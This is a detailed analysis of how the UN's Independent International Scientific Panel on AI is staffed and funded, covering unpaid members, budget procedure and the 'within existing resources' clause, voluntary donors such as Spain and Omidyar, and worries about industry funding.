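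Nationality is also a poor measure of resources. Tandon found more than 350 entries in which an IPCC author's citizenship differed from the country where they worked. In that group, 38 per cent held citizenship in the global south, but only 23 per cent worked there. The limit of two Panel members per nationality spreads the seats across countries but does not ensure that poorer universities hold any, since a scientist from a low-income country may work at a rich university abroad.

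Some countries have few suitable experts, so the same people may receive several requests. Teresa Ludermir, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, is both a senior adviser to the Report and a member of the Panel.

### People who work for AI companies

An AI company can easily afford to let an employee spend a day a week on an assessment. The company may also gain from it, because the employee hears the Panel's discussions early and has a say in the findings. A freelance researcher has no employer to cover that time. If the UN pays nobody, it is easier for industry employees to serve than for freelancers, although the UN also avoids paying a fee to people who already earn a corporate salary.

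Mila dealt with this problem in 2024 by excluding company employees from the section-writing jobs. Such a rule prevents the people with the most direct knowledge of the latest systems from drafting the text. Companies still contribute some of that knowledge by reviewing drafts of the Report, and the writers decide what to do with their comments.

The UN's call has no similar exclusion, so a company may have up to two employees on the Panel. At the June briefing, the European Union's delegate asked how the Panel handles conflicts of interest, given that "many members have affiliations with major tech companies", AI laboratories or national research institutes. Maria Ressa, Bengio's co-chair, had already acknowledged the influence of industry money, on which the field depends heavily, and said the Panel had to stay vigilant about it. Paying members would not remove these ties, because a stipend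 for one day a week cannot replace a salary. Disclosure of interests and rules on when members must step aside would do more to address the conflicts.

### The argument over stipends

The first argument for not paying experts is that it helps keep them independent of the sponsor. A Panel member who receives no fee from the UN has no income to lose by reaching a conclusion that the UN or a powerful government dislikes. This matters more when members might want a second term. But unpaid experts still depend on their employers, which may be state universities, ministries or companies with their own interests in the findings.

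Prestige can also attract experts, much as pay would. In the IPCC survey, 81 per cent of respondents said their involvement had raised their international reputation, and 80 per cent had made professional connections. The Panel's open call drew about 65 applications for each unpaid seat, so the UN does not need to offer money to attract candidates. The number of applications does not show whether the right people can keep up the work for three years, and prestige is worth less to someone whose employer does not value it. Roberts made this point about the IPCC, where involvement "may be great for some" and a real burden for others.

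Paying the 234 authors and review editors who worked on the IPCC's physical science report for 660 hours each at $100 an hour would have cost about $15 million. That is more than the IPCC's whole operating budget, which Inside Climate News puts at roughly $9 million a year, and it covers only one of three main reports. Full pay is unrealistic for a body of that size. For the Panel, it would cost around $1.7 million a year on the assumptions above, which is affordable by the standards of most governments.

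The main argument for stipends is that they would let people serve whose employers will not pay for their time. They would also make deadlines easier to enforce, since a chair has little hold over a volunteer who stops replying to emails. The UN could limit stipends to members who need them. If ten of the Panel's members did, eight hours a week at $100 an hour would cost $416,000 a year. If the problem is time, the UN could pay a member's university to cover teaching, which would help more than a personal fee. But it would have to decide who qualifies, and some members might resent being unpaid when their colleagues were paid.

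The other option is to pay for assistants. In 2022, the leaders of the IPCC's physical science group recommended a fund for chapter scientists, enough for at least one full-time post per chapter in every working group. The senior authors wanted this help, and one wrote that they "cannot imagine" doing the job without it. If each assistant cost $80,000 a year, one for each of the Panel's seven working groups would cost $560,000 a year. Assistants could take over circulating drafts and scheduling from the volunteer facilitators, and could also handle references and figures. They would raise fewer worries about independence than paid members, because they would not vote on or sign the findings.

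The IPCC's experience shows that the boundary between assistant and author needs enforcing. Twenty of its 29 chapter scientists were also credited as contributing authors, and one reported being the main author responsible for a topic. Assistants who end up writing the assessment should be credited as authors and go through the same selection process. Most of the senior authors wanted chapter scientists at their own institutions, which would again favour rich institutions unless the fund gave priority to authors in developing countries.

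Assistants look like the better first use of money for the Panel, since they would save time for all 40 members without anyone having to judge who deserves a stipend. Stipends for a few members would be worth adding if people from poorer institutions began to drop out. Either would need funding, but the General Assembly has told the UN to support the Panel within existing resources.

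## What the UN regular budget provides

The UN regular budget pays for six posts in ODET, the technology office that coordinates the Panel's secretariat alongside its other duties. The General Assembly gave the office $1,543,000 for 2025. The Panel has no budget line of its own, because the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources and mandates". At the rates the UN used for other expert groups, a small budget for the Panel would have been about $0.9 million a year.

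### How a new mandate gets money

The General Assembly adopts the regular budget in late December for the following calendar year. It also passes resolutions that give the UN Secretariat new work, often after officials have drawn up the budget. Rule 153 of the Assembly's rules of procedure requires the Secretary-General to tell member states what a draft resolution would cost before they vote on it.

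One or more states first submit a draft, and budget officials compare its tasks with the work that the budget already covers. If the draft would need more money, the Secretary-General issues a statement of programme budget implications, which lists the new tasks, the departments that would carry them out and the extra cost. The statement also addresses whether a department could absorb the new work by ending, postponing or shrinking other work.

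The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, a small body of budget experts, then questions Secretariat officials and recommends how much to approve. Its advice goes to the Fifth Committee, where all 193 member states negotiate budget matters and usually decide by consensus. The full General Assembly then adopts an appropriation, which is permission to spend up to a stated sum for a stated purpose. Money for late additions to the budget normally comes from a contingency fund.

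The Secretary-General may also give the full costing after the vote, as he did with the Pact for the Future, the 2024 agreement that includes the Global Digital Compact. According to the Advisory Committee's report, the United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), the Assembly's president submitted the draft on 20 September 2024, the Secretariat warned states the next day that 16 of the draft's paragraphs would need money, and the Assembly adopted it on 22 September. One of the 16 was paragraph 56 of the Compact, which promised the Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

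### The 2024 request

The full costing, the United Nations' *Estimaciones revisadas resultantes de la resolución 79/1 de la Asamblea General* (2024), followed on 8 November. In it, the Secretary-General asked for $8,474,000 for 2025, including $3,290,400 for the Compact but nothing for paragraph 56. He said he could not yet estimate the cost of the Panel or the Dialogue because states had not decided how either would work. Once they had, he would assess the cost and advise the Assembly under rule 153.

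The explanation was reasonable, since nobody yet knew how many members the Panel would have or how often it would meet. But it meant the Panel missed a round in which other expert groups got money. The Compact's working group on data governance received $156,900 to fly 48 members from developing countries to a session in Geneva. A 15-member expert group, which the Pact created to find measures of progress beyond gross domestic product (GDP), received $133,100 for travel to two sessions, along with temporary staff and consultants.

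Most of the money requested for the Compact, $2,691,700, was for setting up ODET to replace the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy. Posts accounted for $2,302,900 of this, and the rest was for travel, consultants, equipment and similar expenses. The Secretary-General wanted 16 posts, of which ten would be new and six were existing jobs in the envoy's office that he wanted to move from extrabudgetary funding to the regular budget.

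ODET's functions were to include advising UN leaders on technology, coordinating digital work across the UN and supporting the follow-up to the Compact. The follow-up could include the Panel, but none of the 16 job titles mentioned it. The Secretary-General's request was therefore for a general technology office, and he made it before anyone could say how much of the office's time the Panel would take.

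The Advisory Committee backed the six conversions and recommended against all ten new posts. It wanted a fuller account of the UN's existing coordination bodies, to avoid duplication, and more justification for the office's policy and research section. In its view the conversions would "suffice for the initial operations", and the Assembly could reconsider the office's size in the next budget. It also recommended cutting the travel and consultancy requests by 10 per cent.

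The rejected posts included a director and two policy research officers. The research officers would have been an obvious choice to support a scientific panel, although the Secretary-General had not proposed their posts for that purpose.

The recommended cuts disappointed the British delegate, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Support Proposed Funding to Implement Pact for Future*. The US delegate supported the Pact and the Compact but regretted that the request had reached the Fifth Committee so late in its session.

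The Fifth Committee nonetheless followed the advice. Its draft resolution of 24 December, the United Nations' *Special subjects relating to the proposed programme budget for 2025* (2024), established ODET, converted the six posts and gave the office $1,543,000 from the contingency fund. This was 57 per cent of the request and about 0.04 per cent of the $3.72 billion regular budget for 2025.

The UN's Fifth Committee approved about $4.6 million of the Secretary-General's $8.5 million request, or 55 per cent. This included $2.9 million for the Pact's main text and $1.7 million for the Compact, including ODET's share. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.72 Billion Budget for 2025* compares the full request with only the $2.9 million, which makes the cut look larger than it was.

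The conversions made existing jobs more secure but added no staff. The six posts are the head of the office, four professionals of varying seniority and an administrative assistant. In November 2024 the envoy's office also had three associate experts, whose positions the Assembly did not move to the regular budget. Even if all nine people stayed, ODET was very small when it took on the Panel.

### What "within existing resources" does

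By August 2025, states had settled most of the details that the Secretary-General had lacked, such as the Panel's size, its yearly reports and the Dialogue's length of up to two days. These details were enough for at least a rough cost estimate. Instead, in paragraph 10 of resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to provide appropriate secretariat support within existing resources and mandates.

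The phrase means that the Secretary-General should not expect an appropriation for the new work. He has to use staff whom the Assembly has already funded for other purposes, or find money outside the regular budget. The words "and mandates" mean that an office can help only with work that fits its existing tasks. The Assembly did not name any work that officials could stop doing to make room for the Panel, so it left that choice to them.

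Paragraph 10 also directs the Secretary-General to draw on the rest of the UN system, including the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence. The ITU and UNESCO provide that group's secretariat with extrabudgetary money, according to the Advisory Committee's report. "Existing resources" can therefore include resources from outside the regular budget. The next paragraph of the resolution invites donations.

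It is unclear whether the Secretary-General gave the Assembly the cost assessment he had promised. The UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, a press summary of the 26 August meeting, mentions no budget statement on the Panel's draft, A/79/L.118. It does mention one on another draft, about a trade conference in Geneva whose additional costs Switzerland had agreed to cover. The summary may have omitted a statement on the Panel. If there was one, it probably said that states would not have to approve more money, because paragraph 10 had already ruled that out.

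The wording probably helped the draft to pass. States adopted it by consensus, and the European Union's speaker welcomed this as a sign of the UN's relevance. The United States called for a vote on another resolution that day but not on this one. A draft with budget implications would have gone through the Advisory Committee and the Fifth Committee, giving any doubtful government another chance to weaken or delay it.

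ODET's staff still have to organise the Panel's meetings and publications in time they would otherwise spend on other work, and the regular budget does not show how much time this takes. Member states therefore cannot easily tell whether the Panel needs little staff time or whether ODET is neglecting other work to support it.

### The panel on nuclear war

The UN created another scientific panel at about the same time and did publish a costing for it. In November 2024 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted by 144 to 3 for a 21-member panel on the effects of nuclear war. The members would serve as individuals, as on the AI panel, and report in 2027. The Secretary-General's rule 153 statement, the United Nations' *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), contains these estimates in US dollars:

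| Item | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in six languages | – | 43,200 | 115,100 |
| Chair's travel | 9,500 | 9,500 | – |
| Webcasts | 5,900 | 5,900 | – |
| Video links | 46,000 | 46,000 | – |
| Staff assessment | – | 5,200 | 13,800 |
| **Total** | **61,400** | **109,800** | **128,900** |

Staff assessment is an internal tax on UN salaries. The UN records it as both spending and income, so it does not add to what member states pay overall.

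The three-year total is $300,100, which is very little for a scientific assessment by 21 people. It is low mainly because a rule 153 statement covers only the extra cost to the UN. The table includes no fees for the experts and no travel for the 20 members other than the chair. It also includes no secretariat staff, so the disarmament office would have to support the panel with its existing staff. The draft resolution let the panel commission studies and computer modelling, but the costing includes no money for either.

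The video links would cover 20 meetings a year, without interpretation. The Secretariat explained that it had no mandate to provide remote interpretation for virtual meetings. The AI panel does most of its work online, so the same limit may leave its weekly calls without UN interpreters, unless the Assembly has changed the rule since 2024.

The UN did not appropriate even the $61,400 for 2025. The Secretary-General reported that he needed additional money because he could not identify any work to end or postpone. The Fifth Committee answered, in the United Nations' *Programme budget implications relating to the programme budget for 2025* (2024), that "every effort should be made to absorb" the cost. If officials could not do so, they were to report the extra spending afterwards.

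In the same document, the Committee approved $65,600 to continue investigating the 1961 death of Dag Hammarskjöld, a former Secretary-General, so the small sum was not the obstacle. It also approved $143,800 for a resolution on military uses of AI, which are outside the AI panel's remit. Of the 13 mandates in the document, only the nuclear war panel and a working group on digital security had to absorb their costs. Both had asked for the same sums for webcasts and video links, so the Committee may have thought that existing staff and equipment could provide these.

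The nuclear war panel was still better off than the AI panel in that its cost is on record and the Fifth Committee allowed for the possibility that the cost could not be absorbed. Paragraph 10 has no such provision for the AI panel.

### A rough price for the Panel

The UN's cost estimates for other expert groups suggest what a similar estimate for the AI panel might have been. Document costs are the easiest to apply to the AI panel. The nuclear war panel's final report, at an estimated 40,000 words, would cost $115,100 to issue in the six official languages, or about $2.88 a word. The UN used almost exactly the same rate for an 8,500-word document in its estimates for the Compact.

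Travel costs can be estimated from those of the expert group on GDP, whose $133,100 would have paid for 30 return trips at about $4,440 each, including economy flights and five days' expenses. The data governance group's trips cost less, about $3,270 each, because they were shorter and all to Geneva.

The GDP group's budget also shows what staff cost. The Fifth Committee approved $181,200 less than the Secretary-General had requested for the department that supports the group. It cut $22,000 for consultants and $159,200 for one mid-level officer for nine months, a rate of about $212,000 a year for the officer.

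| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report in six languages | 40,000 words | $115,000 |
| One meeting in person | 40 members | $177,000 |
| Secretariat | Three mid-level officers | $637,000 |
| **Total** | | **$929,000** |

The total depends most on the number of staff. With one officer it falls to about $504,000, and with six it rises to nearly $1.6 million, more than ODET received for all its work in 2025. A second in-person meeting would add $177,000. The table leaves out the thematic briefs, the Global Dialogue and any pay for the members.

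The Panel would have cost $929,000, about one dollar in every 4,000 of the 2025 regular budget. Member states therefore saved very little by ruling out new money, but the Panel went without things that other expert groups had, such as a travel budget. Lack of money may also be why it has published the full preliminary report in only two languages, although its tight deadline may have left too little time for translation.

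### The 2026 and 2027 budgets

The Advisory Committee had left open the possibility of more posts for ODET in the next budget. The closest documented figure for 2026 is the Secretary-General's November 2024 projection of $3,436,900. It assumed all 16 posts, ten of which the Assembly later rejected, so it is a poor guide to what the office received. If ODET kept only its six regular-budget posts, a better estimate is about $1.5 million before any cuts or inflation, roughly the same as in 2025.

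It was a bad time to ask to expand. In 2025 the Secretary-General added cuts to his 2026 budget proposal as part of a reform programme called UN80. He also proposed moving some jobs from New York and Geneva to cheaper cities and merging the UN's payroll teams into one, according to IISD's *UN Revises 2026 Programme Budget Estimates, Responds to UN80 Initiative*. ODET has its headquarters in New York and a presence in Geneva, two of the places where the UN most wants to save money.

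According to allAfrica's *United Nations Revises 2026 Regular Budget Proposal*, the changes were to begin during 2026 and continue in stages, with further reforms in later budgets. This makes "existing resources" a less secure basis for the Panel than it may have seemed in August 2025. Other departments that lose posts have fewer people to lend, so ODET may find it harder to get help with translation, meetings or publicity.

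ODET's 2027 funding depends on the budget that the Assembly normally adopts in the last days of December. The Secretary-General could ask again for some of the posts that the Assembly rejected in 2024. He would have a stronger case now that the Panel has published a report and a thematic brief, but he would also be asking other offices to shrink.

### When member states pay late

An appropriation lets the Secretariat spend money, but the cash has to come from member states. When they pay late or withhold contributions, managers may be allowed to spend only part of their approved budgets. In a December 2024 resolution, the Fifth Committee expressed "deep concern" about the effect of withheld contributions on the organisation. It also acknowledged that cash shortages had caused some of the underspending in political missions, and warned against treating that underspending as a reason to cut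 the missions' budgets.

ODET could face the same difficulty. Salaries account for most of its regular-budget money and are hard to cut quickly, so a shortage would probably affect travel, consultants and recruitment first. The office might be unable to replace staff who leave, and it has only six regular-budget posts.

The penalty for late payment is weak because the Charter lets a state keep its vote until its arrears reach two years' dues. At the meeting where it appointed the Panel's members, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to get below that limit. Their contributions are small. The UN's cash position depends much more on when its largest contributors pay, and the largest contributor objects to the Panel.

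### The US objection

On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the Panel's 40 members. Its delegate expressed a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but had reservations about a Russian member.

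The objection was a sharp change from December 2024, when the Biden administration's delegate called the Pact and the Compact very significant agreements. The objection was about the UN's role, and the United States still owes its full share of the regular budget, including the small part that pays for ODET.

The United States has other ways to affect the funding. By its own count, it gave the UN system $13 billion in assessed and voluntary contributions in 2023, as much as the next four largest donors combined. Paying its regular-budget dues late would worsen the cash shortage for every office, including ODET. It could also press for cuts to ODET in the Fifth Committee. Because the Committee prefers consensus, a large contributor can sometimes win concessions without a majority.

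If it came to a vote, the United States would probably lose. In December 2024, Russia tried to stop the UN from funding several human rights resolutions that it considered politically motivated. The Fifth Committee rejected Russia's proposal by 79 votes to 15, with 52 abstentions. The vote on the Panel's members was even more lopsided, but 72 of the 193 member states did not take part, and a government that supports the Panel might still prefer to save money.

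The lack of a budget line gives the Panel some protection, because opponents cannot remove money that the Assembly never appropriated, and a cut to ODET would also affect other work that they may value. But it also leaves the Panel's supporters with no approved sum to defend. If ODET lost two of its six posts, it could reduce its support for the Panel without the Assembly deciding to do so.

### The 2027 review

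Under paragraph 12 of resolution 79/325, the Assembly may decide whether the Panel's terms of reference should continue at a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Because the resolution says "may" and sets no expiry date, the Panel would not automatically end if states failed to agree. States could also keep the Panel and change its size, duties or funding.

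The members' terms run until 11 February 2029, after the review is due. If the Assembly closed the Panel at the end of 2027, they would have served less than two of their three years. The uncertainty also makes planning harder before then. ODET would struggle to justify a permanent post for a body that might soon close, and a temporary contract is less attractive to good candidates.

Closing the Panel would save the regular budget almost nothing directly. In his 2024 costing, the Secretary-General described ODET's work on emerging technologies as a continuing function, so the six posts would presumably remain. States that want to end the Panel will therefore need arguments other than cost, such as the US claim that the UN has exceeded its mandate.

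States that want to keep the Panel could use the review to ask for a proper costing. By then the Panel should have published two annual reports, and the Secretariat will know how many meetings the Panel holds and how much staff time it needs. If the Assembly renewed the mandate without the words "within existing resources", the Secretary-General would have to issue a statement of programme budget implications, and the Fifth Committee would have to decide on a sum. An early decision would help, because the Assembly is due to adopt the 2028 budget that December. After that, money for the Panel would have to come from the contingency fund or wait until 2029.

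## Voluntary money for the UN panel

The Panel has no budget line, so it relies on gifts for travel and some of its staff. It has named four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a US philanthropy that eBay's founder set up. No published figure shows how much any of them gave for the Panel itself. The largest known gift to ODET since it opened, €3 million from Spain, also pays for a research unit in Valencia. Flying all 40 members to one meeting would cost roughly $131,000.

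### What paragraph 11 allows

In paragraph 11 of resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly encourages states, companies, financial institutions, foundations and other donors to support the "effective functioning" of the Panel and the Global Dialogue. It names only one use, travel for "representatives and stakeholders of developing countries". Panel members serve as individuals, not representatives, so that phrase fits the Dialogue better. But "effective functioning" is broad enough to cover members' flights, extra staff or translation.

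The only condition on voluntary contributions is that they are "made public in the interest of full transparency". The Assembly did not specify when they must be made public, or whether the disclosure must include the amount and any conditions the donor attached, as well as the donor's name. It set no limit on how much one donor may give. AI companies may contribute on the same terms as anyone else, even though the Panel assesses their products.

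In *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2026) repeated the invitation when he announced the Panel's appointment. He urged member states, industry and civil society "to contribute to the Panel's work", which could mean expertise as well as money.

### Where the money goes

Paragraph 11 does not specify an account for voluntary contributions, and the Panel has no known trust fund of its own. Donors can give through a shared fund for digital projects or directly to ODET.

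The shared fund is the Digital Cooperation Fund, which the UN launched in 2023 to pool gifts for work by several of its organisations. In its annual report for 2025, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), the fund asks for "investments" in the Panel and, separately, for money to bring a limited number of people from developing countries to the Dialogue. The report sets fundraising targets for three other projects ($4 million for safeguards on digital public infrastructure, $2 million for a network of mayors and $1.5 million for open-source software) but none for the Panel.

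The Digital Cooperation Fund's *Terms of Reference* (2025) sets out the rules. A donor signs a standard agreement with the Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office of the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which holds the money and charges 1 per cent. The Fund has six themes, including AI governance and inclusive participation. A steering committee divides unearmarked money among them. ODET chairs the committee, and UNDP and the United Nations University are the other voting members. The committee tries to reach consensus, and ODET decides if it cannot.

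The Fund has a stronger disclosure rule than paragraph 11. Its founding agreement requires the UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office (2024) to post information on donors' contributions on the Office's website. The Office's certified accounts, *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026), give every donor's total to the cent. By the end of 2025, 12 donors had paid in $8.58 million. The Fund had distributed $5.68 million of this, including $1.76 million to ODET, and had $3.09 million left after fees, interest and a small refund. The accounts cover all the Fund's themes together, so they do not show how much any donor gave for AI governance.

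Spain and Japan do not appear in those accounts. The Fund's total commitments were still $8.6 million in March 2026, so it had received no large new pledge by the time the Panel first met. Spain's and Japan's support must have gone through another account, come in kind or arrived later. Spain's €3 million, at least, was a contribution to ODET itself. The Fund must publish only its own donors' contributions, so the public depends on Spain or ODET for details of Spain's contribution.

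### The four named donors

The donor list is on the last page of the preliminary report, where the secretariat of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks four donors for "financial and in-kind contributions". It adds that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. The list does not show who gave money and who gave something else. Other records fill in part of the picture:

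| Donor | Nearest documented gift | Connection to the Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | €3 million to ODET, agreed in May 2025 | Partly for secretariat support; no published split |
| Germany | $753,086 to the Digital Cooperation Fund by the end of 2024 | Earlier than the Panel; any later gift is unpublished |
| Omidyar Network Fund | $750,000 to the Digital Cooperation Fund, $400,000 of it in 2025 | Purpose unpublished |
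| Japan | $321,197 to ODET's predecessor, 2021 to 2024 | Earlier than the Panel; any later gift is unpublished |

Some of the older money helped bring about the Panel. The Digital Cooperation Fund paid for a project that kept scientists and policy specialists involved while governments negotiated resolution 79/325. The Fund itself counts the resolution's adoption among the project's results, but the governments might well have agreed without the project.

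### Spain's €3 million

The Spanish cabinet approved the contribution on 6 May 2025, almost four months before the Assembly created the Panel. In *The Government establishes in the Valencian Community a United Nations division* (2025), Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation describes the money as the largest voluntary contribution to the UN in this field. Amandeep Gill, the head of ODET, signed the agreement in Madrid a week later, according to the ministry's *Spain signs agreement with the UN to establish a division* (2025).

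The money pays for a division of ODET in Valencia, based in the offices of another UN agency. Over two years, its staff are to research AI standards and policies, work on classifying risks, and support the secretariats of initiatives that follow from the Global Digital Compact, including the Panel. At the exchange rate at the time, the grant was worth about $1.7 million a year, slightly more than ODET received from the regular budget for 2025.

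The Spanish ministry said openly that it wanted to move the Spanish model of AI "to the center of international negotiations" and to help the Valencia region recover from the floods of October 2024. Spain's ambassador to the UN was also one of the two diplomats leading the negotiations on the Panel.

The division is now called the AI Governance for Humanity Lab. Its director, Ana García Robles, previously ran a European association for the data industry. La Moncloa's *Ana García Robles to head the UN's AI Governance for Humanity Lab* (2026), a notice from the Spanish prime minister's office, says that the €3 million supports both the Panel and the Dialogue. But the tasks it lists for the Lab are mostly about the Dialogue, so the Panel has probably received less than half of the money. The notice came out in April 2026, 11 months after the signing, so some of the grant may last beyond the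 original two years.

### The Madrid meeting

The Panel first met in person in April 2026, for three days in Madrid. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez opened the meeting on 22 April in the lower house of parliament and said it was an honour for Spain to host it, according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026). Spain therefore provided a venue for at least the opening.

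Nobody has published who paid for the flights and hotels. Spain is the most likely source, because it was the host, is on the donor list and had already promised ODET €3 million. Germany, Japan or Omidyar could also have contributed, and employers may have bought some members' tickets.

Bengio described the results of the panel's Madrid meeting at the United Nations briefing on 19 June. The members met less than three months before their deadline. They discussed the report's structure and scope, and formed the small editorial group that later made urgent decisions about the text. Bengio called the meeting "an unequivocal success" and said more meetings would be vital. He then asked the delegates for money, without naming a sum: "It's necessary to continue funding such initiatives, please". The word "continue" suggests that donors had paid for at least part of the Madrid meeting.

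Bengio's account of the meeting is plausible, although he had an obvious reason to praise it, since he was asking for another. The members had been strangers in February, and they held more than 60 online meetings before the report came out. Forty people can agree on an outline more easily in one room than on a weekly call across time zones.

### The cost of another meeting

The United Nations figure for travel by the working group on data governance is $156,900 for 48 trips, or about $3,270 each. At that rate, one trip for each of the Panel's 40 members would cost $130,750.

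A venue, interpreters and staff would cost extra, unless a host lent them. Travel could cost less than this, because the working group's trips were all from developing countries and members who live in Europe would have cheaper flights to Madrid or Geneva. At the GDP expert group's higher rate, the total would be the $177,000 estimated earlier. Donors could also pay only for members whose employers will not. If half the Panel needed help, that would cost about $65,000 at the working group's lower rate.

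ODET could not easily pay for this from its regular budget. For 2025, the UN's budget advisers recommended $125,100 for travel by all of the office's staff, slightly less than the estimated cost of one Panel meeting. Two meetings a year would cost about $262,000. That is a modest amount for a government, and the $3.09 million in the Digital Cooperation Fund would cover it for more than 11 years if the fund paid for nothing else.

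### The donors to ODET's predecessor

The technology envoy's office, which ODET replaced, lived largely on gifts. According to the United Nations, it received $5,271,782 in voluntary contributions from January 2021 to 20 November 2024:

| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| European Union | $1,794,475 |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | $1,500,000 |
| Digital Cooperation Fund | $583,938 |
| Japan | $321,197 |
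| UNICEF | $274,268 |
| Switzerland | $200,000 |
| United Kingdom | $194,693 |
| Gates Foundation | $93,458 |
| Organisation internationale de la Francophonie | $39,752 |

These entries add up to about $270,000 less than the stated total, and the UN does not explain the difference. The office received about $1.4 million a year on average, close to what ODET now gets from the regular budget. The European Union and the McGovern Foundation, a US philanthropy that supports AI projects, together gave 62 per cent of the total. If either had stopped giving, the office would have lost more than a quarter of its voluntary income.

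No AI company gave directly to the office. Foundations provided at least 30 per cent of the money, and more if their gifts to the Digital Cooperation Fund are included, so this work had private funding before the Panel.

### Staff on loan

The preliminary report credits 21 people in the Panel's secretariat. Nine are from ODET, including Gill, and 12 are from elsewhere in the UN. Nine of those 12 are rapporteurs, who usually record and summarise discussions. UNESCO supplied three of them, the ITU and the UN human rights office two each, and the UN's industrial development agency and peacekeeping department one each. The other three people, from the United Nations University, helped with drafting and editing.

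Their own organisations presumably kept paying them. The ITU and UNESCO have budgets separate from the UN Secretariat's, so states that pay into those agencies were indirectly helping the Panel. If all 12 gave a quarter of their time for four months, that would equal one person working for a year. At the UN's rate for a mid-level officer, this work would be worth about $212,000, of which the ITU and UNESCO staff would account for about $88,000. The quarter is an assumption, and the editors probably spent far more of their time on the Panel.

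ODET also seems to rely on outside money for this work. It had six posts in the 2025 regular budget, so at least three of its nine people in the secretariat had other funding, unless the Assembly has added posts since. Two of the nine work on fundraising and logistics.

Borrowed staff bring knowledge of labour markets, human rights or telecommunications that a small office lacks. But their first duty is to their own employers, which can recall them when budgets shrink and have AI programmes of their own. The secretariat has addressed this divided loyalty most carefully for the three editors, who answer to the Panel on the content of its texts and to the United Nations University only on administrative matters. It describes no similar arrangement for the rapporteurs.

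### Earmarks and uncertain income

When donors choose what to fund, other needs can go unfunded. Spain's grant paid for a new unit in a city Spain chose, while the full text of the Panel's preliminary report was available in only two languages. The grant may still have been the best offer available, and ODET probably would not have been better off refusing it, since a government can more easily justify €3 million to its voters when some of the jobs are at home.

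Earmarking also makes it easier to connect a donor with a particular result. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues proposed in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that donors pay into a pool, or into an account reserved for the Panel, so that no government's support "maps onto specific outputs". Although the paper criticises the Panel, Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

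Unpredictable income is already a problem. The Digital Cooperation Fund took in $7.16 million from its launch to the end of 2024, but only $1.42 million in 2025, all of it from the Gates Foundation, Omidyar and Switzerland. It paid out about twice that amount in 2025, and its balance fell by $1.3 million. Governments may have been waiting for the Assembly to settle the Panel's terms, but the Fund had not made up the shortfall by March 2026.

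The move from the envoy's office to ODET also caused uncertainty. In late 2024, officials told the UN's budget advisers that they would ask each existing donor whether it wanted to continue or end its agreement, and that they were not assuming any would continue. The new office would then draw up a fundraising strategy. The Panel has to report every year, and this uncertainty means its members may begin a report without knowing whether they can meet in person before they finish it.

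### Money from the AI industry

Paragraph 11 would allow an AI company to pay for the Panel's meetings. The Panel's costs are so small by the industry's standards that one company could cover them all. If OpenAI had paid for the Madrid meeting, many readers would have distrusted the Panel's September brief on the incident with OpenAI's agents, even if no one at the company had tried to influence it.

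So far the Panel has named no AI company as a donor. But Tucker and colleagues find its funding awkward for a body that warns about concentrated power in AI, because the money comes from three rich governments and Omidyar, a fund with roots in technology wealth. The point about Omidyar is weaker than it sounds, since eBay, the source of that wealth, does not build advanced AI models. Omidyar is better described as a donor interested in technology policy, and it also funds Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism.

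The UN's defence consists of disclosure of gifts, rules for the members and the Panel's control over its own findings. Disclosure is currently incomplete. Tucker and colleagues write that "naming donors is not the same as managing their influence". They want disclosure to cover the amounts, the conditions and the split between money and in-kind support. The Digital Cooperation Fund already publishes the amounts its donors give, so ODET could easily do the same for direct gifts.

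The rules for members are stricter. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. Each member has also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, as UN rules for outside experts require. Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel has not published the members' declarations. The European Medicines Agency, for example, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues also propose a standing committee to decide when a member must withdraw from a discussion. These measures would address members' ties to companies but not limit what a company could give to the secretariat.

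The Panel controls its own findings, which is the best protection against a donor who wants to change a particular passage. The United Nations does not review or approve the findings, so ODET has no formal power to soften a conclusion to please a funder. Donors could still affect the work indirectly by paying for some kinds of meetings or research and not others. Tucker and colleagues want a clearer separation between the scientists and ODET, which has its own policy goals.

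They stress that none of this is evidence that donors have captured the Panel. Its membership shows no sign of capture either. Germany has two nationals on the Panel, and Japan and Spain have one each, but the United States and China, which are not on the donor list, also have two each.

### The separate Global Fund on AI

Guterres has also called for a Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion, to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. The voluntary money for the Panel has a different purpose, and the Panel would need only a tiny fraction of that sum.

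The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) says that building AI capacity takes computing power, data in local languages, AI models that countries can adapt and people with the skills to use them. It sorts countries into five levels of AI development and suggests that those at the bottom would depend mainly on public money, philanthropy or aid, because private investors would expect too little return. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

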